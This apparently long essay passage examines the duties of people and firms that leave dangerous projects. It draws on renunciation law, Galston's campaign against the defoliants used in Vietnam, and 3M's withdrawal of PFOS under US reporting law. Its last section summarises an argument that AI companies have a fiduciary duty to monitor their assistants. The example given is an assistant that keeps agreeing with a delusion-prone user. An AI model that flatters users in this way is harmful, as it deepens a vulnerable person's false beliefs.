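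People who act alone can usually withdraw just by stopping. Lippke, in *Attempts and Renunciations*, imagines a sniper who lies in the weeds outside a business rival's house, then picks up his rifle and walks away when the rival appears. The rival is safe from him, at least for that day. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report #18* (2018) would excuse most people who abandon an attempt, but not a bomber who has already started the timer. Someone who leaves a plan that involves other people has to do something that would stop them, such as persuading them or telling the police in time. The engineer whose dam exists only on paper may be like the sniper, who only has to stop.

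### Late warnings and postponed crimes

A warning to the police has to be "timely". The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Renunciation of attempt, solicitation, or conspiracy; affirmative defense* defines a warning as timely only if the police, acting reasonably on it, would have the opportunity to prevent the crime. This definition covers people charged with attempting a crime, asking someone else to commit one, or conspiring to commit one. The state's separate rule for accomplices, *Liability for conduct of another; exemption from complicity*, uses the same phrase, "timely warning", so the definition is a natural guide there too.

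By this standard, an engineer who telephones the town an hour before the dam breaks has given a timely warning only if an hour is long enough to get people out. According to the official commentary, a timely warning is enough even if the police then fail to act, because it makes little sense to punish someone for relying on them. The requirement is stricter for a person who tries to prevent the crime without the police. Her effort must be one that would have worked in any circumstances she could reasonably foresee.

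New York's rule is more relevant to pauses because it covers postponement. Under the New York Penal Law's *Renunciation*, a helper must withdraw before the crime, make a substantial effort to prevent it, and give up his criminal purpose voluntarily and completely. Deciding to postpone the crime is not a complete renunciation, because the helper still intends it to happen. Neither is deciding to pick another victim or a similar target.

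A pause in a dangerous project might seem to fail the same test. It depends on what people mean to go back to. Suppose a laboratory stops an experiment until it has built a room that will contain the germs. Its scientists still want to do the experiment, but no longer in the way that put people at risk. If they plan to resume in the old room once a journalist has lost interest, they have only moved the date, and New York's reasoning applies to them. It also applies to a firm that drops a hazardous product and launches a near copy of it. (What conditions justify a pause is a question that biologists later had to answer for their own experiments.)

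New York's rule also excludes people who turn back because the crime has become harder or the police are more likely to catch them. This exclusion seems less relevant to hazardous projects. If a firm abandons a dam because it fears a lawsuit, the people in the valley are just as safe as if it had acted out of concern for them. Its motive still matters when deciding whether to trust it with another dam.

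### Why the law lets people turn back

The commentary on the Hawaii Revised Statutes gives two reasons for the defence. The first is that someone who turns back has shown that his criminal purpose wasn't firm, so he is less dangerous than his earlier conduct suggested. The second is that the law should give people who have started on a crime a reason to stop. When the crime is about to happen, it is harder to believe that the person's purpose was weak, but persuading him to stop is most valuable then.

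Brookbanks reports that William Young, a judge on New Zealand's Supreme Court, called this kind of reasoning unrealistic because few people in the middle of a crime know enough law to respond to the incentive. Young also thought the defence was more likely to help people whose efforts to stop the crime failed, presumably because when those efforts succeed, there is no completed crime for anyone to be an accomplice to. His point about ignorance seems right for a group of teenagers on a school staircase, but it is weaker for engineers and scientists, who can learn what their profession expects of them years before they need to leave a project.

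Cassidy and Massing (2012), in *The Model Penal Code's Wrong Turn*, object to a related defence for people charged with conspiracy, the crime of agreeing with others to commit a crime. A person can be guilty of conspiracy even if nothing further happens, but the Code gives a complete defence to a conspirator who gives up the plan and thwarts it, for instance by telling the police. Cassidy and Massing think this is inconsistent with punishing people as they deserve, because joining a conspiracy already harms society in a way that an unfinished attempt does not. They also reject the practical arguments for the defence, and they want states to deal with the unfair parts of conspiracy law directly.

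They are right that turning back doesn't change what someone has already done. But a plotter who expects to be convicted either way has less reason to call the police, and that call could matter a great deal in terrorism cases, which are among their concerns. Their argument also mostly doesn't apply to the accomplice rule, because an accomplice who withdraws in time does so before the crime he would otherwise answer for is committed.

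Someone who joins a lawful project and only later learns that it is dangerous did no wrong by joining, so she has nothing to renounce from before she knew.

### Leaving before it matters

New Zealand's Supreme Court requires a helper to show the others clearly that she is withdrawing, and to take reasonable and sufficient steps to undo her earlier part or prevent the crime. Brookbanks thinks this makes sense for *substantive withdrawal*, his term for leaving shortly before the crime. He proposes a separate defence of *pre-emptive withdrawal*, which would not require telling anyone, for someone who left so early that the help had stopped making any difference.

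Brookbanks draws on an English case of 1672 in which three men rode out to rob travellers on the highway. One took another road and never rejoined the others, who committed a robbery later that day. He was not an accomplice, although he doesn't seem to have said he was leaving. The UK Supreme Court used the case in 2016 to illustrate how a person's encouragement could have "faded to the point of mere background" by the time of the crime.

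In Brookbanks's example, two people plan a murder, and one of them agrees to bring the victim to the scene. A week beforehand, he changes his mind and leaves town without telling anyone. The other man finds the victim and kills him alone. Brookbanks would hold the man who left guilty of conspiracy, but not of murder. The defence would apply only if his earlier acts had no effect on the crime, the killer had no reason to expect his support, and he neither knew of the killing nor could have influenced it. Brookbanks expects such cases to be rare, and he acknowledges that New Zealand's courts haven't recognised the defence.

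The distinction makes sense as an account of who helped cause what. It would not have helped Formella, because the thieves were still counting on him. Rotblat could not have used anything like it either, since his measurements in Liverpool had already helped start a bomb programme. But the distinction settles little morally, as the case of the man on the bus shows. He knew that his partner wanted someone dead, and he could have telephoned the victim. Even if he contributed nothing to the murder, he had a duty from capacity to warn the victim.

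### Dangerous projects that break no law

The idea from the accomplice rule that applies best to dangerous projects is that help can still have effects after the helper leaves. An engineer's drawings are no safer after she resigns. Her reputation may also keep reassuring people, much as the thieves still felt safe without a lookout. If an inspector leaves without telling her colleagues that she has stopped checking the wall, they may assume it is fine, so she should tell them. Someone who supplied a vital component should do more than someone who only praised the plan.

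An employee who leaves a project usually can't take back her contribution the way an accomplice might take back weapons he supplied. The firm owns her drawings, and she can't make her colleagues forget a method she has taught them. Trying to undo her work would also often be wrong. Thieves have no right to carry on with a theft, but a lawful project may be worth its risks, and her colleagues may have better reasons than she realises for thinking so. A rule requiring every worried employee to deprive her work of all effect would encourage sabotage by people who were mistaken. Correcting her own errors and explaining the hazard are safer substitutes, because other people can check whether she is right.

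The Code's definition of an accomplice also requires a purpose that people on lawful projects normally don't have. They want a dam or a medicine, and the danger is a side effect. They can still have duties when they leave, as the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Levesque* (2002) shows. A couple living in an empty warehouse in Worcester knocked over a candle during a fight, tried to put out the fire, and left when they couldn't. They had a working mobile phone and passed several open shops, but called nobody. Someone else reported the fire more than an hour and a half later. Six firefighters died in the building.

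A lower court had dismissed the manslaughter charges because it thought the couple had no legal duty to report the fire. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court reinstated the charges. It held that people whose actions create a life-threatening risk must take reasonable steps to reduce it, even if they created the risk by accident. The couple couldn't have put the fire out, but they could have reported it. The court contrasted them with a passer-by who sees a fire, so the duty it described is close to a legal version of the duty from contribution. The court decided only whether the prosecution could go ahead, but its principle fits an engineer who discovers a flaw in her finished dam better than the accomplice rule does.

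The law's treatment of timing is harder to apply to dangerous projects. The exam theft was a single planned event, so a court could ask what Formella had done before it happened. But a chemical may harm people gradually over thirty years, and a weak dam may stand for fifty. A person who leaves such a project often has no clear deadline for acting and cannot be sure later that her contribution has stopped having an effect. She may have to correct a warning several times as new evidence comes in, or hand the task to someone who can.

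The accomplice rule also relies on the police, who have the power and the duty to stop a theft. That is why a helper in Hawaii has done enough once he warns them in time. People leaving a lawful project may find that no agency has authority over the hazard, or that the only one able to stop the work is paying for it, as the American government was at Los Alamos. Writing to such an agency is not equivalent to calling the police. They may still owe the people at risk a direct warning. Formella had only to speak to a janitor, but they could break a contract or a secrecy law by giving that warning.

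## Arthur Galston and the defoliants used in Vietnam

Years after finishing his doctorate, the American botanist Arthur Galston learned that army scientists had drawn on his doctoral research in their search for chemicals that would strip the leaves from forests. The US military sprayed such chemicals, called defoliants, over Vietnam from 1961 to 1971, and Galston spent years trying to stop the spraying. Unlike Rotblat, who left Los Alamos, Galston had no project to leave, because he had never worked on a weapon.

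### From soybeans to Agent Orange

In the early 1940s Galston was a student at the University of Illinois, trying to make soybeans flower earlier. Most varieties grown in the state flowered too late to set pods before the frost, as Peterson (2004) explains in *Arthur W. Galston*. The synthetic chemical 2,3,5-triiodobenzoic acid (TIBA) sped up flowering, but high concentrations made the leaves fall off. Galston finished his doctorate in 1943, moved on to other research and thought no more about the side effect.

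Agent Orange, the defoliant that American forces used most, did not contain TIBA, the compound in Galston's thesis. It was an equal mixture of two weedkillers, 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T, according to Zierler (2008), in *Inventing Ecocide*, a history of the scientists' campaign against the spraying. Both disrupt a plant's hormones, so that it grows uncontrollably until its leaves shrivel and drop. But popular accounts often trace Agent Orange directly to the thesis. Living on Earth's *Agent Orange Researcher Passes* (2013), for example, says that the army used his compound to create it.

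2,4-D did not come out of Galston's thesis either. Four research groups in Britain and the United States had synthesised it independently in 1940, according to *Fungal biodegradation of chlorinated herbicides*, and a scientific paper described its structure in 1941. *Plant hormones in war and peace* (2001) traces these weedkillers to American university research on plants in the late 1930s and 1940s. During the war, many of the researchers came to see hormones as a way to poison plants rather than make them grow.

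A smaller claim has some support. Chou reports in *Arthur William Galston (1920–2008)* that two senior plant physiologists from Fort Detrick, the army's centre for research on chemical and biological warfare, told Galston that his thesis had led them to investigate 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T. This is plausible, since TIBA also acts on plant hormones and Galston had recorded that it removes leaves, the effect the army wanted. He probably gave the army a useful idea, but other people had already made 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T, and the army might well have thought of using them without him.

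If that is right, Galston had only a weak duty from contribution. He had a much stronger duty from capacity, because he understood how these chemicals act on plants and was senior enough for other botanists to listen to him.

### The campaign against the spraying

President Kennedy's government began the spraying to deprive communist guerrillas of cover, and it also sprayed crops to deprive them of food. The programme grew much larger under President Johnson. Zierler calculates that aircrews sprayed 15 million of the total 20 million gallons between 1966 and 1969.

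A few scientists had been protesting since 1964. In August 1966 Galston prepared a resolution at a meeting of American plant physiologists, who sent it to Johnson as a petition, without success. They warned of immediate and long-term danger to the region's ecology, animals and people, and pointed out that destroying crops would hurt women and children who weren't fighting.

Three years later Galston gave an address as retiring president of the Botanical Society of America, and the society's bulletin printed it the following March as *Plants, People and Politics* (Galston, 1970). He estimated that American forces had sprayed about one and a half million acres of forest and a quarter of a million acres of cropland in 1968 alone. He conceded that removing plant cover had saved American lives, but objected that nobody had tested repeated spraying on Vietnam's own plants and soils, and that a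 single spraying seemed to kill large areas of mangrove. He urged botanists to support a proposal in Congress for an international commission to investigate the damage.

In the same address, Galston said that it would be folly for farmers to give up chemicals, and he called 2,4-D "and its relatives" non-toxic in normal farming. Before the address appeared in print, he added a note saying that new evidence showed 2,4,5-T caused birth defects in mice and rats, possibly because of a dioxin impurity.

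The evidence on dioxin came from tests that Bionetics, a private laboratory, ran on pregnant rodents and reported to the government. Chou dates the tests to 1966 in one place and 1967 in another. If either date is right, officials had the results at least two years before Galston wrote his note.

Galston and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard geneticist, took the findings to Lee DuBridge, President Nixon's science adviser. Galston already knew DuBridge from their time at the California Institute of Technology. In an oral history interview, *Arthur W. Galston* (2004), Galston recalled that DuBridge had called him in there and warned him that his political activities would do his career no good.

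The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) also sent a team to Vietnam in 1970, on a trip that Meselson planned. *Refoliation*, a 1974 magazine article by Dixon, reports that the team found sprayed areas where plants had failed to grow back, and suspicious links between the spraying and birth defects. The team estimated that 600,000 people had lost their food supplies. Nixon decided in late 1970 to phase out the spraying, and it ended in 1971.

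Dixon thinks Nixon's decision came directly from the team's report, while Chou gives more weight to the tests on rodents. Zierler credits the scientists, led by Galston, with forcing an end to the programme, but he argues they succeeded because Americans were losing faith in fighting communism abroad and starting to worry about the global environment. His explanation seems the best of the three, because it also accounts for the failure of a similar warning in 1966. The scientists couldn't stop the spraying at its height, and Galston's share of their eventual success is hard to separate from Meselson's.

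The scientists who opposed the spraying may have had more influence on later wars than on Vietnam. Nixon wanted the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons, but his government maintained that it didn't cover weapons that harm plants. The scientists replied that spraying on this scale couldn't harm only plants. They persuaded the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to make ratification depend on giving up herbicides in war. In 1975, President Ford renounced the first use of herbicides in war, against military advice.

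### Galston's argument for staying involved

Galston wrote in 1972 that he used to think a scientist could stay clear of the harmful consequences of science by not working on any project that might be put to destructive ends. He had since learned that people can twist almost any finding. A scientist who cares about the consequences of his work, he concluded, can only "remain involved with it to the end". One can set out his reasoning like this:

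1. A scientist has some responsibility for what people do with her findings.
2. People can turn almost any finding to harmful ends, so she can't meet this responsibility just by choosing harmless projects.
3. Once she has published a finding, she can't take it back.
4. She can still influence how people use it, because she understands it and others will listen to her.
5. If she can meet a responsibility only by acting after publication, then she ought to act after publication.
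6. So she ought to stay involved with her findings for as long as people may use them to do harm.

Galston's argument needs a third step that he didn't state, which is that he had no project left to abandon. An accomplice can sometimes get back the weapons he supplied, and an engineer can stop designing a dam, but Galston had finished his soybean experiments long before he heard from Fort Detrick, and giving up botany wouldn't have saved any mangroves. He could only warn people about the defoliants, watch how the military used them, and oppose their use.

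The second step is easy to overstate. Even if people could misuse almost any finding, some are much easier to misuse than others, and Thomas Douglas is right that a scientist can often see a clear route from a project to a weapon. She should still avoid such projects, but Galston's argument shows that avoiding them isn't enough.

### Harm that other people chose

The first step is the most controversial, because presidents and generals, not Galston, decided to spray Vietnam. NZPA-Reuter's *Effects of Science* reports that Lord Brain, a British neurologist, made a similar defense of scientists at the AAAS's annual meeting in December 1964, saying that scientists, as scientists, are not responsible for decisions that belong to society as a whole.

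Brain was right that the people who ordered the spraying are to blame for it. But Galston could be blameless for the spraying and still have a duty to warn people about it. Similarly, it would be strange if the mechanic who found shotguns in a car refused to call the police because robbers make their own choices.

Galston also had more reason to speak because people had chosen the harm. Speaking out can't stop a fault in the rock from giving way, but it can lead a president to change his mind, and voters too if they know the facts. In his 1969 address, Galston said that he trusted the people of a democracy to decide important matters for themselves, but that the Defense Department had deprived them of information about chemical warfare. By explaining what the chemicals did to forests and crops, he was helping the public make the decision that Brain wanted to leave to it.

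Other people's choices affect who should repair the damage. The American government sprayed the land, so it owed far more than Galston, a botanist whose thesis had given its scientists an idea. He nevertheless chaired the Scientists' Institute for Public Information, which by 1974 was campaigning to set up a botanical research institute in North Vietnam to help make the land productive again. This was admirable, but probably more than he owed.

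### What he could not have foreseen

Brain also said that scientists often can't foresee the consequences of their discoveries. Dixon calls this the conventional response and notes that Galston didn't give it, although he could have. Nobody would expect a student growing soybeans in 1943 to predict a war in Vietnam. Galston was neither reckless nor negligent by the definitions Heather Douglas takes from Feinberg.

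But this excuse ran out once the two men from Fort Detrick had spoken to him and newspapers had reported the spraying.

It is harder to say what Galston owed before he learned that others had found a use for his discovery. If a scientist must stay involved to the end, perhaps he should have been checking for such uses all along, but that seems too strict. A volitionist wouldn't blame him, because he didn't know he needed to check. An attributionist probably wouldn't either, since forgetting a side effect in soybeans doesn't show a lack of concern for other people. Someone who discovers a new nerve poison has much less excuse for not wondering who might use it.

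Galston also failed to foresee the danger from dioxin, even after years of campaigning. In August 1969 he was still telling botanists that the relatives of 2,4-D, which include 2,4,5-T, were non-toxic on farms. Because he was still following the subject, he could correct himself in print a few months later. The best reply to the objection about foresight is that scientists who can't predict how a finding will cause harm have more reason to keep watching after they publish it.

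### How much a lifelong duty can ask

Galston published more than 300 papers, and trying to follow the consequences of all of them would have left him little time for anything else. It is also unclear how far back the responsibility would go. In his address he traced herbicides to Charles Darwin's research on how plants bend towards light, so by a loose enough standard Darwin would share responsibility for Agent Orange. A duty that made basic research impossible would do society great harm, and Galston thought that researchers with no practical aim often turn out to be the most useful.

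His wording is more moderate than "to the end" suggests. He wrote that a scientist would want to follow a discovery through if it had some impact outside the laboratory, and even then only "in most instances". Most findings never have an impact that anyone needs to worry about, so the duty may require nothing until the scientist sees some sign of serious harm, such as a visit from Fort Detrick. She should then find out what is happening and tell people who can stop it. How much more she should do depends on how large her contribution was, how serious the harm is and whether anyone else understands it. Manufacturers such as 3M usually have a greater duty than she does, since they profit from the product and can pay staff to monitor it.

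Scientists can also share the work. Galston told the botanists in 1969 that they should send "a delegation" into politics while others kept the laboratories running. He wanted the delegates to be established scientists with secure jobs, because campaigning takes time away from research and can make enemies. This fits a duty from capacity, since the work goes to those who can do it most effectively and with the least risk to themselves. It is harder to square with his later view that each scientist must follow her own discovery. The two views are compatible if the discoverer must make sure that someone competent is dealing with the problem but can then step back. She should still answer that person's questions and correct her own mistakes.

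Some hazards last longer than anyone can monitor them. *Associations Between Neurological Diseases and Dioxin Exposure Originating from Agent Orange* describes heavy dioxin contamination at former American airbases such as Da Nang and Bien Hoa, where crews spilled herbicides while loading them and people dumped what was left after the war. Zierler, writing in 2008, found that dioxin persisted at such sites. Galston died that year. He had taught bioethics to Yale students from 1977 to 2004 and was still lecturing about Agent Orange at 85. Lambeck reported in the *Connecticut Post* that Galston told one audience, "I feel this responsibility," and warned those planning careers in science that someone might one day use their work to do harm.

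## 3M and the chemicals it stopped making

In May 2000 the American manufacturer 3M announced that it would stop making a group of chemicals it had sold for about forty years. By then it had found them in the blood of the general public. In 2023, long after that production had ended, 3M agreed to pay American water suppliers more than $10 billion over pollution from these chemicals and others like them.

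The chemicals belong to a family called PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances). They contain carbon atoms bonded to fluorine, and almost nothing in nature breaks that bond. The best known of the chemicals 3M gave up in 2000 is PFOS (perfluorooctane sulfonate). According to Higgins (2003), in *3M and the Withdrawal of PFOS*, manufacturers put PFOS-based chemicals in carpets, food packaging and firefighting foam because they repel both oil and water and withstand conditions that would destroy most other chemicals. This durability also makes PFOS persist in rivers.

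### What 3M knew, and when

The first sign of trouble came in 1975, when two university scientists, Warren Guy and Donald Taves, asked 3M whether its products might be the source of a fluorine compound they had found in samples from blood banks. Over the next few years, 3M found raised fluorine levels in its own workers' blood, and monkeys died in a PFOS study it had commissioned. Most of this became widely known only in 2018, when Minnesota's attorney general released company records from a lawsuit over polluted water.

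These results gave 3M a strong reason to find out how far its chemicals had spread, but the company took about twenty years to do so properly. The results don't prove that 3M knew it was harming the public, because the monkeys had swallowed far more PFOS than anyone gets from a carpet, and the workers handled the chemicals every day.

In the late 1990s 3M found traces of PFOS in blood from the general population and told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The campaign group EWG dates this to 1998, when 3M also sent the agency studies showing liver damage in rats. Higgins writes that neither 3M nor the EPA thought the blood results alone showed a substantial risk. 3M then ran more toxicity tests and paid universities to study what happened to PFOS in the environment. PFOS didn't biodegrade, and it turned up in fish, birds and marine mammals around the world.

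Richard Purdy, an environmental scientist at 3M, thought the company was moving too slowly. He resigned in 1999 and sent his resignation letter to both 3M and the EPA. Lion's *Manufacturer Agrees to $850,000,000 Fluorochemicals Settlement* mentions the episode. Unlike Rotblat, who left Los Alamos under a cover story, Purdy gave his reasons to an agency that could act on them.

### The announcement of May 2000

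On 16 May 2000, 3M (2000) announced that it would largely end production of these chemicals by the end of the year. The chemicals brought in about 2 percent of its nearly $16 billion in annual sales, and about 1,500 of its 71,000 employees had jobs connected with them. 3M expected a one-time charge of around $200 million. It attributed the decision to its "principles of responsible environmental management".

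Higgins largely accepts that explanation. He argues that the EPA could hardly have forced 3M to stop. To ban a chemical already on the market, the agency had to show that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk, after weighing its benefits and the available substitutes. The EPA had spent nearly ten years and compiled a 45,000-page record to ban asbestos, and a court still struck the ban down. The agency had much weaker evidence on PFOS. Higgins also thinks that fear of lawsuits played at most a minor part in 3M's decision, since nobody had shown harm at the levels found in people.

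He is probably right that 3M did more than the law could have made it do. But he was writing in 2003, before the penalty for late reporting and before most of the older records came out, and he relied partly on what a 3M representative told him. The decision was also less spontaneous than 3M's press release suggests. According to EPA (2000), it followed negotiations between the agency and the company.

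The two announcements also described the danger differently. 3M assured customers that "our products are safe" and that the traces in people posed no health risk. On the same day, the EPA warned that the chemicals could pose a long-term risk to people and the environment. Someone who read only 3M's announcement would have learned that the chemicals were in people's blood, but not why that might matter. A fire chief who still had foam in storage would have had little reason to stop using it.

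The EPA was too optimistic about what stopping would achieve. Its head, Carol Browner, promised that "future exposure to these chemicals will be eliminated". PFOS doesn't break down, so people were bound to remain exposed to what 3M had already sold or released. DuPont, which had bought the related chemical PFOA from 3M to make Teflon, began making its own. 3M reformulated Scotchgard with a shorter PFAS molecule that leaves the body much faster but also persists in the environment. That was probably an improvement, though 3M was again selling a chemical that would be hard to recover.

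### The duty to report a substantial risk

Under Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must inform the EPA immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. They don't have to report it if they know that the agency already has adequate information. In practice, firms usually have 30 days to report, according to EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice*.

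A company decides whether a risk is substantial by how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e) Reporting Guide* (1991) explains that the more serious the effect, the less evidence of exposure the company needs before reporting. If a study finds cancer or birth defects in animals, the chemical's presence on the market is enough evidence of exposure. The company shouldn't wait for conclusive proof, and it may not weigh the product's benefits against the risk. The threshold is low because the agency uses these reports as an early warning. In its case against DuPont over PFOA, EPA (2005) argued that missing reports impair its ability to protect people.

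Employees have this duty too, but the EPA treats them as having met it once they have told a designated supervisor everything relevant, provided the company has a proper procedure for such reports. The company must then tell them whether it sent the information to the EPA and, if it didn't, that the law protects their right to go to the EPA themselves. This seems a sensible way to share a duty to warn, because an engineer who tells her manager about a crack doesn't also have to write to the government, but does find out whether the company has.

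The duty does not cover new information about a chemical that a firm no longer makes or sells, according to EPA's 1991 guide. The agency repeated this on its *Reporting Requirements* page, archived in 2009. Newer guidance has replaced the guide, which EPA keeps as a historical reference, and the agency's current web pages don't mention discontinued products. But the Act's wording still supports this reading, since the Act applies to a person who "manufactures" a chemical, in the present tense.

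So a company can end its duty to report under Section 8(e) by abandoning the product, even if the product is still in the soil. Suppose a firm stops making a chemical in June and learns in July, from a study of its retired workers, that the chemical causes cancer. The law does not require it to tell anyone, although it may know more about the chemical than any other organisation. The EPA encourages such firms to report voluntarily, because others who still handle the chemical can use the information. The firm still has a moral duty to warn people, because stopping production ends neither its duty from contribution nor its duty from capacity.

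If the firm had received the study in May, it would have had to report it. Stopping production in June would presumably not cancel that duty, just as resigning doesn't undo an earlier breach.

### The penalty for reporting late

In April 2006, six years after its announcement, 3M agreed to pay a penalty of $1,521,481 for 244 counts under the Act. EPA's *3M Company Settlement* (2006) lists violations including late reporting of substantial risks and failures to notify the agency about new chemicals. 3M had found the problems in an agreed audit of 28 business units and facilities and had disclosed them voluntarily. A press report reposted by Toner News as *3M to pay $1.5 million for EPA violations* ties several of the counts to PFOS and related compounds.

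The settlement weakens Higgins's view that 3M had approached the EPA long before it had to, but doesn't refute it. 3M neither admitted nor denied breaking the law, and the EPA made findings in only ten instances. The agency did say that the audit had produced valuable, previously unreported information about toxic substances in the environment, which regulators and scientists could have used sooner.

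3M's penalty came to about $6,200 a count. A few months earlier, DuPont had agreed to a $16.5 million settlement for eight counts, seven of them under section 8(e). WaterWorld's *DuPont to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA case over Teflon chemical* reports that this was the largest civil administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained. The counts weren't equally serious, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. 3M had also come forward, while DuPont had to answer a complaint, and it makes sense to treat a firm more gently for owning up. But 3M's penalty was less than one percent of the charge it had expected from closing the business, and a penalty that small gives a firm little reason to report on time.

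### The duty to warn after a sale

A different American rule deals with products that people already own. Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute published in 1998, makes a seller liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after the sale, if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. A reasonable seller would do so when four conditions hold:

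- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
- A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

A Restatement summarises and tries to improve the law made by judges, and it is not binding in a state until that state's courts adopt it. Some states recognise only a narrower duty to warn after a sale. Where section 10 does apply, it applies even if the seller has stopped making the product, a case that section 8(e) leaves out.

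Airports and fire departments that had bought foam containing PFOS meet the conditions well. A manufacturer usually knows its large customers, and those customers could store the foam safely or stop training with it. A family drinking from a well near the airport meets the conditions less clearly, because the manufacturer never sold them anything and may not know they exist. The manufacturer could still warn the water supplier or the health department.

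The Restatement imposes a much narrower duty to recall a product than to warn about it. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a law or government order required the recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. Unlike an accomplice who has supplied weapons, a manufacturer can usually meet its legal duty by telling people about the danger. This is a realistic standard for PFOS, which can't be recalled once it has entered a river.

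### What 3M paid, and what it still makes

3M settled with Minnesota in 2018 for $850 million. In June 2023 it agreed to pay public water suppliers across the United States between $10.3 billion and $12.5 billion by 2036 for PFAS testing and treatment. Many of the suppliers blamed firefighting foam for the PFAS in their water. A federal court approved the agreement in March 2024, and 3M did not admit liability.

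Even the lower settlement figure equals about 32 years of sales from the business that 3M decided to close in 2000. This comparison is rough, since it ignores inflation and the settlement also covers other PFAS, but it gives some idea of how much a company may still have to put right after an early exit. Knowledge of the hazard also kept growing after 3M left. In 2003 Higgins wrote that PFOS was toxic only at doses many orders of magnitude above the highest likely human exposure, but in 2024 the EPA limited it in drinking water to four parts per trillion.

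3M went on making other PFAS for another 25 years. In December 2022, it announced that it would stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025 and would "work to discontinue" using them in its products by the same date (3M, 2022). It met the first target, as The Minnesota Star Tribune reported in January in *3M ends PFAS manufacturing on schedule* (2026). It missed the second, and acknowledges that the work is still going on. ChemSec, a campaign group, objects in *3M promised to phase out PFAS by the end of 2025* (2026) that thousands of 3M's products still contain PFAS. 3M now has to buy the PFAS for these products from other manufacturers.

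Work at 3M's factories also continued after the company closed the production lines. 3M's *Operations and innovation* describes how the company's water treatment plants will go on removing PFAS left over from earlier manufacturing. A duty from contribution requires a polluter to do this cleanup. It is expensive, and a company that left the business by going bankrupt might not be able to do it.

### Products that the maker can still change

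A chemical company loses control of its product once a customer takes it away, whereas software companies often keep control for years because they can send updates. The European Union accounts for this difference in its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, people can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but they must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

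The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. American law is less settled on this point. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that the Restatement's rules on defective products apply to "tangible personal property".

A manufacturer in Europe can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the cause was within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. For example, a company might sell an internet-connected heater and then drop the product. Two years later, researchers find that a stranger can switch the heater on remotely and start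 a fire. The directive doesn't itself oblige the company to issue an update. But if the company could have fixed the fault and didn't, it will probably be liable for the fire, even though the heater was safe by the standards that applied when it was sold.

A manufacturer that drops a product can therefore still be liable for it while it can make the product safer. An owner who refuses to install an update can't blame the company for the lack of one. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for some injuries that are slow to appear. The rule resembles a duty from capacity, although it applies only to manufacturers and other businesses that supply the product. It would do little for people who drink water containing PFOS, because an update can't make the PFOS already in a river safer.

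### Whether ignorance pays

Duties that depend on knowledge may reward companies for not looking for dangers. Suppose two firms sell similar solvents. One pays for a long study on rats, finds tumours, reports them to the EPA and loses its customers. The other never runs a study, has nothing to report and takes over the market. A careful manager at the second firm might advise against testing because the results could only cause trouble.

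American law used to make this problem worse for older chemicals such as PFOS. Higgins explains that the EPA could order tests if it showed that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that large amounts were reaching people or the environment. Without data, it usually couldn't show either. A firm that did no tests avoided the duty to report and made it harder for the agency to order them. Congress gave the EPA wider powers to order tests in 2016. The incentive is fairly clear at 3M, whose blood tests and toxicity studies helped to end a product line worth $320 million a year.

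The law already limits how far a company can benefit from ignorance. In *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a set of answers for companies, EPA treats a company as knowing whatever a prudent person in the same position could reasonably be expected to know. Negligence and deliberate avoidance don't release a firm from its duty to report, so a manager can't leave the laboratory's email unopened and claim that he had nothing to report. But EPA adds that section 8(e) isn't meant to compel firms to search for information, so he may still be free not to hire the laboratory.

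Section 10 of the Restatement goes a little further, because it covers risks that a seller "reasonably should know" about. Under its official commentary, constant monitoring of every product is too heavy a burden, but a seller may have to investigate once it has reasonable grounds to suspect an unknown risk, especially a grave one. Makers of prescription drugs have a continuing duty to test and monitor. Under the European directive, a manufacturer may argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but the test is the state of scientific knowledge in general, so keeping its own staff uninformed does not help it. Countries may withdraw this defence.

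The moral version of the objection is weaker still, because culpable ignorance is no excuse. But this answer works only if there is a duty to find out, and that duty must have limits, because testing costs money and no company can look for every possible harm. Companies should probably have to investigate more as their products become more widespread and harder to recover. By that standard, 3M should have studied the public's exposure to PFOS long before the late 1990s, since it knew the chemical was extremely durable and had heard in 1975 that something like it was in people's blood.

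### Lange on the duty to find out

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, defends a duty of this kind for companies that run AI assistants. He argues that such a company can be a fiduciary. A fiduciary, typically a trustee, has undertaken to act in another person's interest and uses their own judgement over interests that the other person can't adequately protect. An AI developer controls how its assistant behaves and what it remembers, and users can't inspect the training or monitoring behind it. Lange thinks that even if the company never promises in writing to look after users, it takes on the duty by designing an assistant to seem attentive and concerned for them, because this invites them to rely on it.

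A fiduciary's duty of care includes acquiring the knowledge needed to make good decisions. Suppose someone prone to delusions talks to an assistant every day, and it keeps agreeing with him. His beliefs drift over several months. He is unlikely to notice because he reads one reply at a time, but the company could detect the pattern in data from many users. Lange concludes that the company has "an obligation to know". This answers the objection about ignorance, because a company that could detect the harm but doesn't look for it has breached its duty, even if it couldn't have prevented the harm.

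The duty has limits, since fiduciary law requires only reasonable inquiries. Companies will be tempted to say that monitoring costs too much, so Lange wants outsiders with no commercial ties to check that claim. They would need access to the training data, the monitoring systems and the company's own cost estimates, and the authority to publish what they find. A company that calls monitoring infeasible but never lets anyone check hasn't shown that it acted reasonably.

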